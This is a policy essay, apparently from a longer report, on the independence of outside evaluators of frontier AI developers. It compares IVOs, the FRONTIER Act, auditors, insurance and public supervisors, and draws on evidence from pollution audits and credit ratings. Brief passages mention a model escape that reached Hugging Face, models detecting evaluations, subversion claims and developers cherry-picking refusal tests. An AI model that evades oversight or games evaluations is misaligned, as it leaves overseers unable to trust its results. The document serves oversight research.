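Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version. The government would authorise as many private bodies as it thinks fit, and a developer could opt in to one of them. That body would check that the company meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from tort claims (civil suits for harm) when a customer misuses its model. Ball wants these bodies to oversee whole companies rather than single models, partly because developers update their models almost weekly and a certificate for one version would soon be out of date.

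Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned the proposal into model legislation. Under it, a state would authorise the private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify companies that volunteer. Fathom describes IVOs as experts "fully independent from industry", but a company would still decide which IVO to hire.

The danger is that IVOs will compete by being lenient. Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, expects developers to shop for the IVO that grades most gently. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies that were under pressure to please the issuers of securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

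A hypothetical example shows how strong an IVO's incentive to be lenient could be. Suppose an IVO has five clients that each pay it $20 million a year. A harsh report carries a 30 percent chance of losing the client, an expected loss of $6 million. A lenient report carries a 2 percent chance that the government will revoke the IVO's licence and end its $100 million business, an expected loss of $2 million. Leniency is more profitable as long as the risk of revocation is below 6 percent. With two clients, the IVO would have only $40 million to lose, and that threshold rises to 15 percent. Few companies build the most advanced models, so an IVO might well have only two clients.

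Shielding certified companies from lawsuits adds to the problem. A company that is liable for harm has reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Weil argues that once a certificate protects the company from lawsuits, the company has reason to take only the precautions that earn the certificate.

Supporters answer that the government will revoke the licences of lenient IVOs. Weil replies that spotting leniency takes expertise the government lacks, which was the reason for using private bodies. That seems too strong, because a regulator could send the same model to two IVOs and investigate when their findings differ, which takes less skill than designing the tests. The regulator would still need some people who could tell which IVO was right, and enough political backing to act against a powerful company's preferred verifier.

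Fathom has since partly conceded the point. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or loss of control over a model. It also accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than compulsory certification, and leaves open whether there should be one IVO or several. A single IVO would prevent companies from shopping around, but nobody could compare its findings with a rival's.

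### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It is not law, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it in committee in September.

The bill would create two kinds of outside check. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an IVO, which would judge whether the framework is good enough. The IVO's judgement matters more, because a company could pass the audit by following a bad framework.

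Under the bill, the developer "shall retain" both the auditor and the IVO, so it would choose and pay them. The bill bans financial interests between a developer and its auditor, and it forbids the developer to tie the auditor's pay to the result. It has no such express bans for IVOs, but it requires a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to write rules on their conflicts of interest and funding. The section on IVOs sets no minimum term and does not stop a developer from switching IVOs after a bad report, although the Under Secretary's rules might.

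Congress would set the basic standard that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would approve them before granting a licence. An earlier draft gave the government more of this work. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would have set the acceptable level of risk with help from security agencies and outside experts. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill's flexibility because it avoids fixing technical standards in law. But two IVOs could therefore judge similar companies by different tests, and a developer could pick whichever suited it.

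Several parts of the bill discourage leniency. The IVO must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It also has good reason to record any problems it finds, because it loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

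The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments to reproduce an earlier finding. The bill allows the order to go to "a licensed IVO", which seems to include one that the developer did not hire. This may be the bill's best protection against leniency, because an IVO would know that a competitor might repeat its work.

The bill also addresses the problem METR had with Anthropic's redactions. The Under Secretary could read the full report and rule on whether a disputed redaction was justified, so the company would no longer make the final decision.

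However, an IVO would risk very little money. The House of Representatives bill gives it immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a careless IVO approved a model that destroyed a billion dollars' worth of property without hurting anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO. Immunity might attract firms that would otherwise find the work too risky, but a lenient IVO would have little to lose except its licence.

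According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk. If the federal rules on IVOs' independence proved weak, a state could not require stricter ones.

### Connecticut, California and Europe

Connecticut has enacted a smaller, voluntary scheme. OLR (2026), the state legislature's research office, describes a pilot that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. The consumer protection commissioner may approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant proposes which risks it will assess, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. The commissioner can suspend or revoke an approval, for example if a material fault in the IVO's methods results in a verified model causing the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent. A later law, Connecticut General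 Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), replaced the original provisions with ones that the legislature's analysts call substantially similar.

A developer that takes part can use its certificate as evidence if someone sues it for injury or property damage, unless it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required. It can't use the certificate against the state's attorney general, so a private body's approval doesn't block public enforcement. The official analysis does not specify who selects and pays the IVO, but Weil expects the developer to do both. Applicants must at least submit a policy on conflicts of interest.

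California's SB 813 would have given developers protection from tort liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. According to Weil, the developer would typically have selected and paid that body. The bill failed, and Virginia has so far only asked a state commission to study the idea.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that the code requires independent assessment in certain situations. Models that pose systemic risk normally need outside evaluation in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe with regard to the same risk. It can also go ahead without outside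 evaluators if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Although the code requires independence, the developer still finds and appoints the evaluators.

The exception for a failed search is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer less reason to look hard for one. The House of Representatives bill has a similar weakness, because the duty to hire an IVO begins only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client. Until then, the largest developers would need only the annual audit.

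### Auditors who answer to another auditor

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a profession modelled more closely on financial auditing. Its 48 authors include Ball, Weil and staff of METR and Apollo Research, though they did not all endorse every part of it. Many of them work for organisations that could be hired to do the audits.

Under the paper's scheme, auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms meant to stop companies from shopping for a favourable opinion. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to observe a cooling-off period. The auditor would define the measures and could widen the inquiry if something unexpected came up. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Companies would probably keep paying their auditors at first, because the paper calls for urgent work on alternatives but doesn't settle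 on one.

A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would enforce the rules. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Weil's doubt about expertise applies here too, but a specialist nonprofit could probably pay more than a government department and hire faster.

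Strict financial rules would make it harder to find auditors. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some of the best candidates come from AI companies and hold shares they can't sell for some time. A ban on holding any equity would exclude them, and a long cooling-off period would exclude others until their knowledge was out of date. A limit on how much income an auditor may take from one client would be hard for a new firm to meet, because it usually starts with one client. But without such a limit, that client could put the firm out of business by leaving.

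Freedman and Hadfield think the shortage of experts is exaggerated. They say that METR, Apollo, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and the big audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise, but that no system requires and rewards its use. Freedman is Fathom's chief executive, so he has an interest in the idea's success, but the argument is plausible for computer security and company governance. It is weaker for tests of whether a model would deceive its makers, because METR is still small and a legal duty can create demand for experts much faster than anyone can train them.

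Both *Frontier AI Auditing* and the FRONTIER Act would let a lead auditor hire specialists for parts of the work. For example, a large accounting firm might review who approved a launch while a small biosecurity group tested the model. This lets scarce experts serve more companies, but the conflict-of-interest rules then have to cover the specialists too, as the bill's rules do.

Even an auditor with no financial ties to the company may have to trust much of what the company says. The paper describes four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, and nobody yet knows how to reach the top two. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Changing who pays the auditor would remove a reason to overlook missing records, but it would not help the auditor discover that they were missing.

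### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund instead of paying assessors directly. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, this comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million each, about what a large American company pays for its financial audit.

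The fund could pay for many assessors. If each costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million pays for 20 and $50 million for 100. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic used the equivalent of two and a half. The fund would also have to pay for computing, which can be expensive for demanding tests, so the actual number would be lower.

The fund would decide who qualifies as an assessor and which methods are acceptable, after consulting industry, universities and nonprofits. It would move assessors to a different company after a set period so that they don't grow too close to one client. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Because the fund would pay assessors from pooled money, a developer that received a harsh report could not hire someone else the next year.

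Developers would still have some influence as a group. They compete, but they might all prefer easier tests for a danger that every advanced model poses. If contributions were voluntary, an unhappy company could also stop paying. A compulsory levy at a rate fixed by law would prevent that.

Choosing who runs the fund is harder. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could launch it, perhaps by expanding the existing AI Safety Fund, and they cite the Meridian Institute's independent management of that fund as a precedent. But the developers' own Forum took over the fund when the institute closed, so the precedent also shows how easily control can return to the companies. A new fund would need rules for replacing its manager that don't leave the choice to the contributors.

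Even an assessor that the pooled fund chooses and pays can't examine training records unless the developer agrees or a law compels it. The House of Representatives' bill leaves selection and payment with the developer but requires the developer to give its IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. A country could combine the fund with the bill's access requirements.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

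Weil proposes requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer must pay for harm the developer causes, so it assesses the company before setting a price and can insist on safety measures as a condition of cover. It can use its own experts or hire an outside evaluator. The government sets the minimum amount of cover and checks that the insurer can pay its claims, but doesn't have to judge whether a model is safe.

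The developer would still choose the insurer and pay the premium, so this design doesn't fully meet the demand that the company neither choose nor pay its evaluator. Weil argues that the payment matters less when a mistake costs the insurer money. An evaluator working for the insurer would report to a client that wants an accurate answer, whereas an IVO that wrongly approves a model keeps its fee.

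The history of product testing gives this idea some support. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electrical faults were burning down buildings they had insured. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they demand a safe one. But an AI model may harm a company that never bought it, as happened to Hugging Face, and the model's customers may not care enough about that risk to pay for rigorous tests.

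Insurers may also take into account more of the benefits of safety than any one client does. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner gets only part of that benefit, while an insurer that covers the whole street gets much more of it. An insurer of several AI developers might similarly pay for research that made all of their models safer.

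But insurers know very little about this risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, but insurers never developed a way to check security well enough to improve it. Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

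Weil replies that insurers have often covered risks that had no record of past losses. They insured satellites before there was any history of failed launches, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. An insurer can charge more when it is unsure of the risk, which rewards developers that make their systems easier to assess. Policies usually last a year, and a major change, such as a new training run or the release of a model's weights, could trigger another assessment.

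These are good answers for losses that happen fairly often, but an insurer can misjudge the risk of rare losses for years without finding out. If the chance of a claim is 2 percent a year, there is an 82 percent chance that ten years will pass without one. During that time, an insurer that charged too little would look more successful than its careful competitors and might take their customers. Competition could then reward leniency, at least until the first large claim.

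Catastrophes are a harder case because an insurer can't lose more than it has, so its premiums would understate the risk. Suppose an accident that would cause $1 trillion of damage has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the expected loss of an insurer with $20 billion in capital is only $20 million, so the premium would reflect about 2 percent of the expected damage.

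Weil accepts this limit and says that insurance alone is not the answer to the most extreme risks. He would make insurers disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep public oversight of dangers that the premium doesn't cover. He also suggests making all the leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as American nuclear operators do after an accident. He hopes that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment of models during tests, will also reduce the extreme risks. They probably will reduce the risk of escapes like the one that reached Hugging Face, but a precaution against a common software fault may do nothing to reduce the risk from a biological weapon.

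Supporters of insurance and supporters of IVOs may need each other. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that insurers can't price AI risk until governments clarify who is liable. Freedman and Hadfield add that insurers need a trusted outsider's assessment, which an IVO could provide. Weil thinks an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could connect verification to insurance. If the insurer hired the IVO, the developer would no longer choose its verifier directly, and the IVO's client would lose money if the IVO was too lenient.

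### Supervisors on the public payroll

Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. In the United States, examiners from public agencies work inside the largest banks and have a legal right to see their records. The agencies select the examiners, pay them and decide when to reassign them. An agency with the same powers over an AI company would not need the company's consent or its approval of a research question.

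Banking also shows that these powers don't guarantee tough supervision. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the country's biggest banks, asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to lead a review of what had gone wrong before the financial crisis. His report found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and were often reluctant to challenge their own managers. One person he interviewed described seeing capture, in which supervisors come to share the outlook of those they supervise, within three weeks of a supervisor starting the job.

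The banks had not chosen or paid those examiners, although they elected six of the New York Fed's nine directors. Supervision still weakened because the examiners dealt with the banks every day and their own managers were cautious. This is a serious problem for the view that independence depends mainly on who chooses and pays the evaluator. A supervisor of an AI company would rely even more on the company's engineers for explanations, because the technology is newer and changes faster. Moving examiners between companies would help, though they would lose the use of some of what they had learned, and managers could protect examiners who disagreed with their colleagues.

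Companies can sometimes choose a public supervisor too. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched federal regulators by changing the legal form of its bank. Its new regulator was the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress later abolished. Both the old and new regulators relied on fees from the firms they supervised. A single national AI supervisor would prevent developers from choosing between regulators inside the country, though a developer could still threaten to move its work abroad.

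In *Send Them In*, Leicht suggests a middle course in which the government secures access for outside evaluators and gives them a stronger role. He argues that giving national security agencies too much power would replace reckless labs with an ill-equipped military establishment. Under his approach, evaluators would depend on the government's consent instead of the company's.

That would be awkward because governments are also customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A department that relies on a model has good reason to want it tested, but may also resist a finding that would take the model out of service. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes requiring audits of the systems governments buy, especially for health and defence. This would work well while officials were choosing a supplier, but less well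 once they depended on one.

The FRONTIER Act separates these roles only in part. The Commerce Department would license IVOs, while other departments do much of the buying. But the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and could decide, without the Under Secretary's agreement, whether to suspend a dangerous model. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from the federal government's own lawful activity. An IVO could therefore examine how a private customer might cause a disaster with a model, but would have no duty to assess the same danger from lawful military use.

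## The view that published evidence matters more than independence

Licensed verifiers, auditors and public supervisors all need a standard to check a company against. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has one for loss of control, the risk that people could no longer stop or correct an AI system. Cotra works at METR but wrote the post in a personal capacity. It appeared about two weeks after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access.

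### Too early for an audit

An accountant can audit a company because accounting has rules about what counts as revenue. Cotra thinks the science of loss of control has no similar rules. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. The companies' safety claims are also too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover every important question about the risk.

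Cotra therefore wants evaluators to focus on producing evidence. An investigator would start with a hypothesis about a danger, look for inventive ways to test it, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they could use the evidence to form their own view on hard scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluator's judgement.

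Competitors would also benefit from published evidence, since AI companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, which rarely describe the methods in enough detail for others to copy them. Outside scientists could join the discussion too. A catastrophe would hurt them as much as anyone, but they have less to gain than a company's employees from moving fast. A company would also find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator, because other scientists could judge the quality of the investigation.

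Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) share Cotra's view that the science is immature. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, they called current evaluation insufficient and questioned the validity of common benchmarks. The group included staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, who had no obvious reason to disparage their employers' tests.

Five days after Cotra's post, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed a different remedy, in which evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo's four claims about subversion at OpenAI fit this design. A definite claim can be shown to be false, whereas an open-ended investigation may never reach an answer. But developers will not make claims about dangers they have not thought of, and Cotra's approach is better suited to finding those. Her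 argument is weaker for ordinary questions of fact that auditors can already check, such as whether a monitor was switched on or who approved a launch. Cotra accepts that such work is valuable.

### Access without evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title, and asks how to ensure that the access that companies have promised leads to useful results. An evaluator could spend a month in a company's offices and still produce nothing readers can use, because it asked the wrong questions or isn't allowed to share the answers.

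For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, recalls that every question needed an obvious link to misalignment. METR could ask whether any model's design let it reason in something other than English, which all four companies said it did not, but could not ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had supplied. For months only a few people at METR could discuss the material, and new considerations quickly came up once a wider group did.

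On this view, an evaluator with a conflict of interest may deserve more trust than an independent one if it publishes its evidence. Suppose a developer's staff publish every question, answer and scoring rule from a test, while a government laboratory announces only that the same model is safe. An outsider can find mistakes in the developer's report, including mistakes that favour the developer, but has no evidence from the laboratory to examine.

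The US government's position is similar to that of the laboratory in this example. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a secret framework for judging which advanced models companies can release. The group Protect Democracy sued to see it and obtained 132 pages of records, which in Marcus's view revealed it only "very partly". In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. Developers don't choose or pay these officials, but politicians may still influence them. If the officials' reasons stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether that has happened.

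### Letting strangers look for flaws

Evidence can also come from people who test a company's models without being invited. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms of service banned independent tests for most of the sensitive flaws in their models. The bans deter criminals, but they also worry honest researchers, who could lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. Companies had already suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

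Longpre and colleagues describe people who might study a milder problem than the one that concerned them, or tell only close contacts what they found. This account comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, so it does not show how common this behaviour was. Some companies ran access programmes for researchers but chose who got in, and there was a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

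The paper proposes that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect people who test models in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts, either by letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers or by giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, more than 350 people signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour.

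In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) argues mainly that in-house testing covers too little. Longpre praises companies' own testers, but notes that about a billion people were using these systems in dozens of languages, probably including some that no tester spoke fluently. A doctor or a journalist may notice a fault that an engineer would miss. Software companies already reward outsiders for finding security holes, and Google alone had paid them $12 million in the previous year. But people who found other kinds of AI flaws tended to tell nobody, email a single company or post on social media. Longpre wants a standard report that would go to every affected developer, because the same trick can often work on several companies' models.

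This approach has an advantage over anything a company publishes about itself because the company cannot choose which flaws strangers look for. However, strangers can test only released models, and much of the danger arises before release. Their reports also show that a flaw exists but not how often it occurs. A hundred reports of a model giving dangerous advice might come from a thousand attempts or from ten million.

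Companies can still refuse to protect these researchers. In January, the security company HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other organisations can adopt. CyberScoop reported that the safe harbour builds on a US Justice Department policy covering good-faith security research. HackerOne had pressed the department to explain how that policy applies to AI.

### Disclosure, reasons and bias in law

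Public law treats impartiality and openness as separate duties. The rule against bias governs who may decide a case, and the hearing rule governs what the affected person must be allowed to know and answer.

In *Applicant VEAL* (2005), the High Court of Australia reviewed a tribunal's decision to refuse refugee status to a man from Eritrea. Someone who wished to remain anonymous had sent the authorities a letter making damaging claims about him. The tribunal did not tell him about it, and said it had given the letter no weight. The court held that the tribunal had still acted unfairly because it should have told him the substance of the claims, though it could withhold the letter itself and the writer's name.

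The duty to give reasons is narrower. In *Public Service Board of NSW v Osmond* (1986), the same court held that administrators have no general common-law duty to explain their decisions. In Australia, that duty usually comes from statute.

Openness does not excuse bias, however. The council in *Isbester* gave written reasons for destroying the dog, but Hughes had drafted them, and the court still overturned the decision. A court would not accept good reasons in place of an impartial decision-maker, whereas this view suggests that readers of AI evaluations should accept good evidence in place of an independent evaluator. That is easier to justify for a model test than for a benefits ruling, but only if somebody can repeat the test.

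*VEAL* also suggests handling secrets by disclosing the substance and withholding the source. METR did something similar when it listed the kinds of evidence that Anthropic had redacted from its report. A summary may be enough for someone to answer an accusation, but checking a calculation usually requires the numbers.

### An accurate pass rate from a chosen test

An overseen party that publishes its results can still choose what to measure. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that make and sell AI play a large part in designing and promoting its evaluations, which serve both as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation.

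Suppose a developer runs six tests of whether its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, each with 200 requests. The model refuses 83, 86, 88, 89, 91 and 97 percent of them. The developer publishes only the 97 percent result, along with all 200 requests from that test, the answers and the code. Everything in the report is true, but a reader would think the model failed 3 percent of the time, when it failed 11 percent of the time on average across the six tests.

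A sceptic who reruns the published test will get about 97 percent again. The chosen test may be easier than the others, and repeating it will not reveal that. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by contrast, luck inflated the best of several scores, so fresh votes could correct it.

A published pass is also weaker evidence of safety when the developer could try more tests. Suppose a safe model has a 90 percent chance of passing any one test and a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance. If the developer names one test in advance and the model passes, that result is nine times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. If the developer can try six tests and publish any pass, a dangerous model has about a 47 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of passing at least one, and a safe model is almost certain to. The published pass is then only about twice as likely with a safe model. This calculation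 assumes that the tests make mistakes independently. Tests of one model often share weaknesses, so the real effect would usually be smaller.

The developer may have had honest reasons for dropping the other five. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a failure can come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness, and that prompt wording and model settings are part of what a test measures. Three prompt wordings and two settings would turn one set of questions into six tests. An engineer trying them in turn might see this as getting the test to work.

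Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. A reader who asked those questions would catch a company that stretched one good score into a claim that its model was safe from misuse by hackers, but would not discover that a developer had left five tests unpublished. The developer could solve that by naming its test in advance or publishing a log of everything it tried, but someone with access to its records, not just the published evidence, would have to check that the log was complete.

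Companies may also be able to choose which outside reports the public sees. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which they wrote for METR, or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers of published reviews cannot tell how many others a company has blocked. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports under a later arrangement.

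### Secrets, spoiled tests and absent readers

Developers keep some evidence secret for safety and commercial reasons. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. That would make more evidence public, but readers would still have to trust the evaluators about what stays secret.

Cotra recognises these limits. She welcomes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which anyone could see nearly everything that AI researchers see. But she admits that it would wipe out enormously valuable trade secrets and much of the United States' lead over China. METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in, which she considers fairly transparent, left out its prompts and code.

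Publishing a test can also ruin it. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, apply Goodhart's insight that people start to aim at a measure instead of what it is supposed to track. They add that advanced models can detect an evaluation and infer its purpose. If an evaluator releases its questions, a developer can train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators, like developers, need secrecy, and that current methods protect evaluators poorly. An evaluator could release old questions and keep new ones private, but readers would then have to take the latest score on trust.

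Even when a test is public, few people have the computing power and access to rerun it. Longpre and colleagues add that a researcher often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

On this view, few people need to rerun a test, because one capable critic can expose a mistake for everyone else. Cotra thinks researchers at competing companies have the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to do this. These researchers also have conflicts of interest, but others could check their complaints against the same published evidence. However, competitors would have much less reason to point out a weakness that their own models share.

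## Does being chosen and paid by the audited party change the findings?

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial, run with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010, that tested a different arrangement at about half the plants in two industrial regions. The trial is probably the best evidence on whether an auditor's findings depend on who chooses and pays the auditor.

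### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat had required yearly audits of its more heavily polluting plants since 1996. Auditors were supposed to visit each plant three times a year, measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and report to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false readings. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the trial, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants paid about 24,000 on average for an audit, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

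The trial covered 473 plants. The old system continued at 240 of them, and the other 233 got a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning the plant.
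4. In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also took readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, because the plant then passes and a much lower number might look suspicious.

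Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system gave false passes to about 29 percent of readings. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of them in the second year), and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. The change therefore can't be explained by better auditors joining the new system.

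The plants under the new system also polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves it. The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in less than 10 percent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 percent where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Honest audits of AI developers might achieve much less if nobody punished bad results.

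### What the trial can and cannot separate

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so their results don't show how much of the 80 percent effect came from random assignment, central payment or repeat checks. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor paid from a central fund can still win work by being lenient if the plant chooses the auditor, and a plant can bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checks the auditor's work. The new fee was also nearly double the old average, which gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off.

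The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. When it started, the pollution auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants and to the earlier trend. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat checks improved accuracy. Auditors under the old system reported more accurately after engineers had rechecked one of their other clients, even though the plants still chose and paid them.

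The trial therefore supports changing selection, payment and checking together, but it doesn't show that changing who pays would have been enough to make the auditors honest. When Gujarat extended the reforms across the state in 2015, plants still paid for the audits. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random and each plant pays a fixed amount. The plant loses its bargaining power because it can't choose the auditor or negotiate the price.

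The national government has since copied part of this. The rules issued by India's environment ministry (2025) require auditors to be assigned at random but leave fees to later guidelines. They also let companies hire auditors to check their own compliance. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules do not address conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid.

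### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but Moody's began charging the borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P until S&P switched, and then the gap disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about 20 percent of a rating category on average, which saved a borrower roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

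The comparison with Moody's rules out any cause that affected both agencies equally, but S&P might have changed something else that year. S&P might also have been too harsh before, in which case its new ratings were more accurate. But neither possibility easily explains why S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade.

More recent studies found similar favours. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, found that agencies rated mortgage-backed and similar securities more favourably when the issuer brought them more business, especially when the deals were very complex. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study of India by Baghai and Becker, who found that agencies rated an issuer 0.3 notches higher if they also sold it other services (one notch is the step from A to A-minus).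 These effects are much smaller than the fraud in Gujarat. The finding about complex deals is the most worrying for AI, because AI evaluators make many judgements that outsiders can't easily check.

If investors pay for credit ratings instead of the companies being rated, raters may simply favour the investors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises an experiment in which participants' ratings favoured the paying investor's interests, but less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice the bias.

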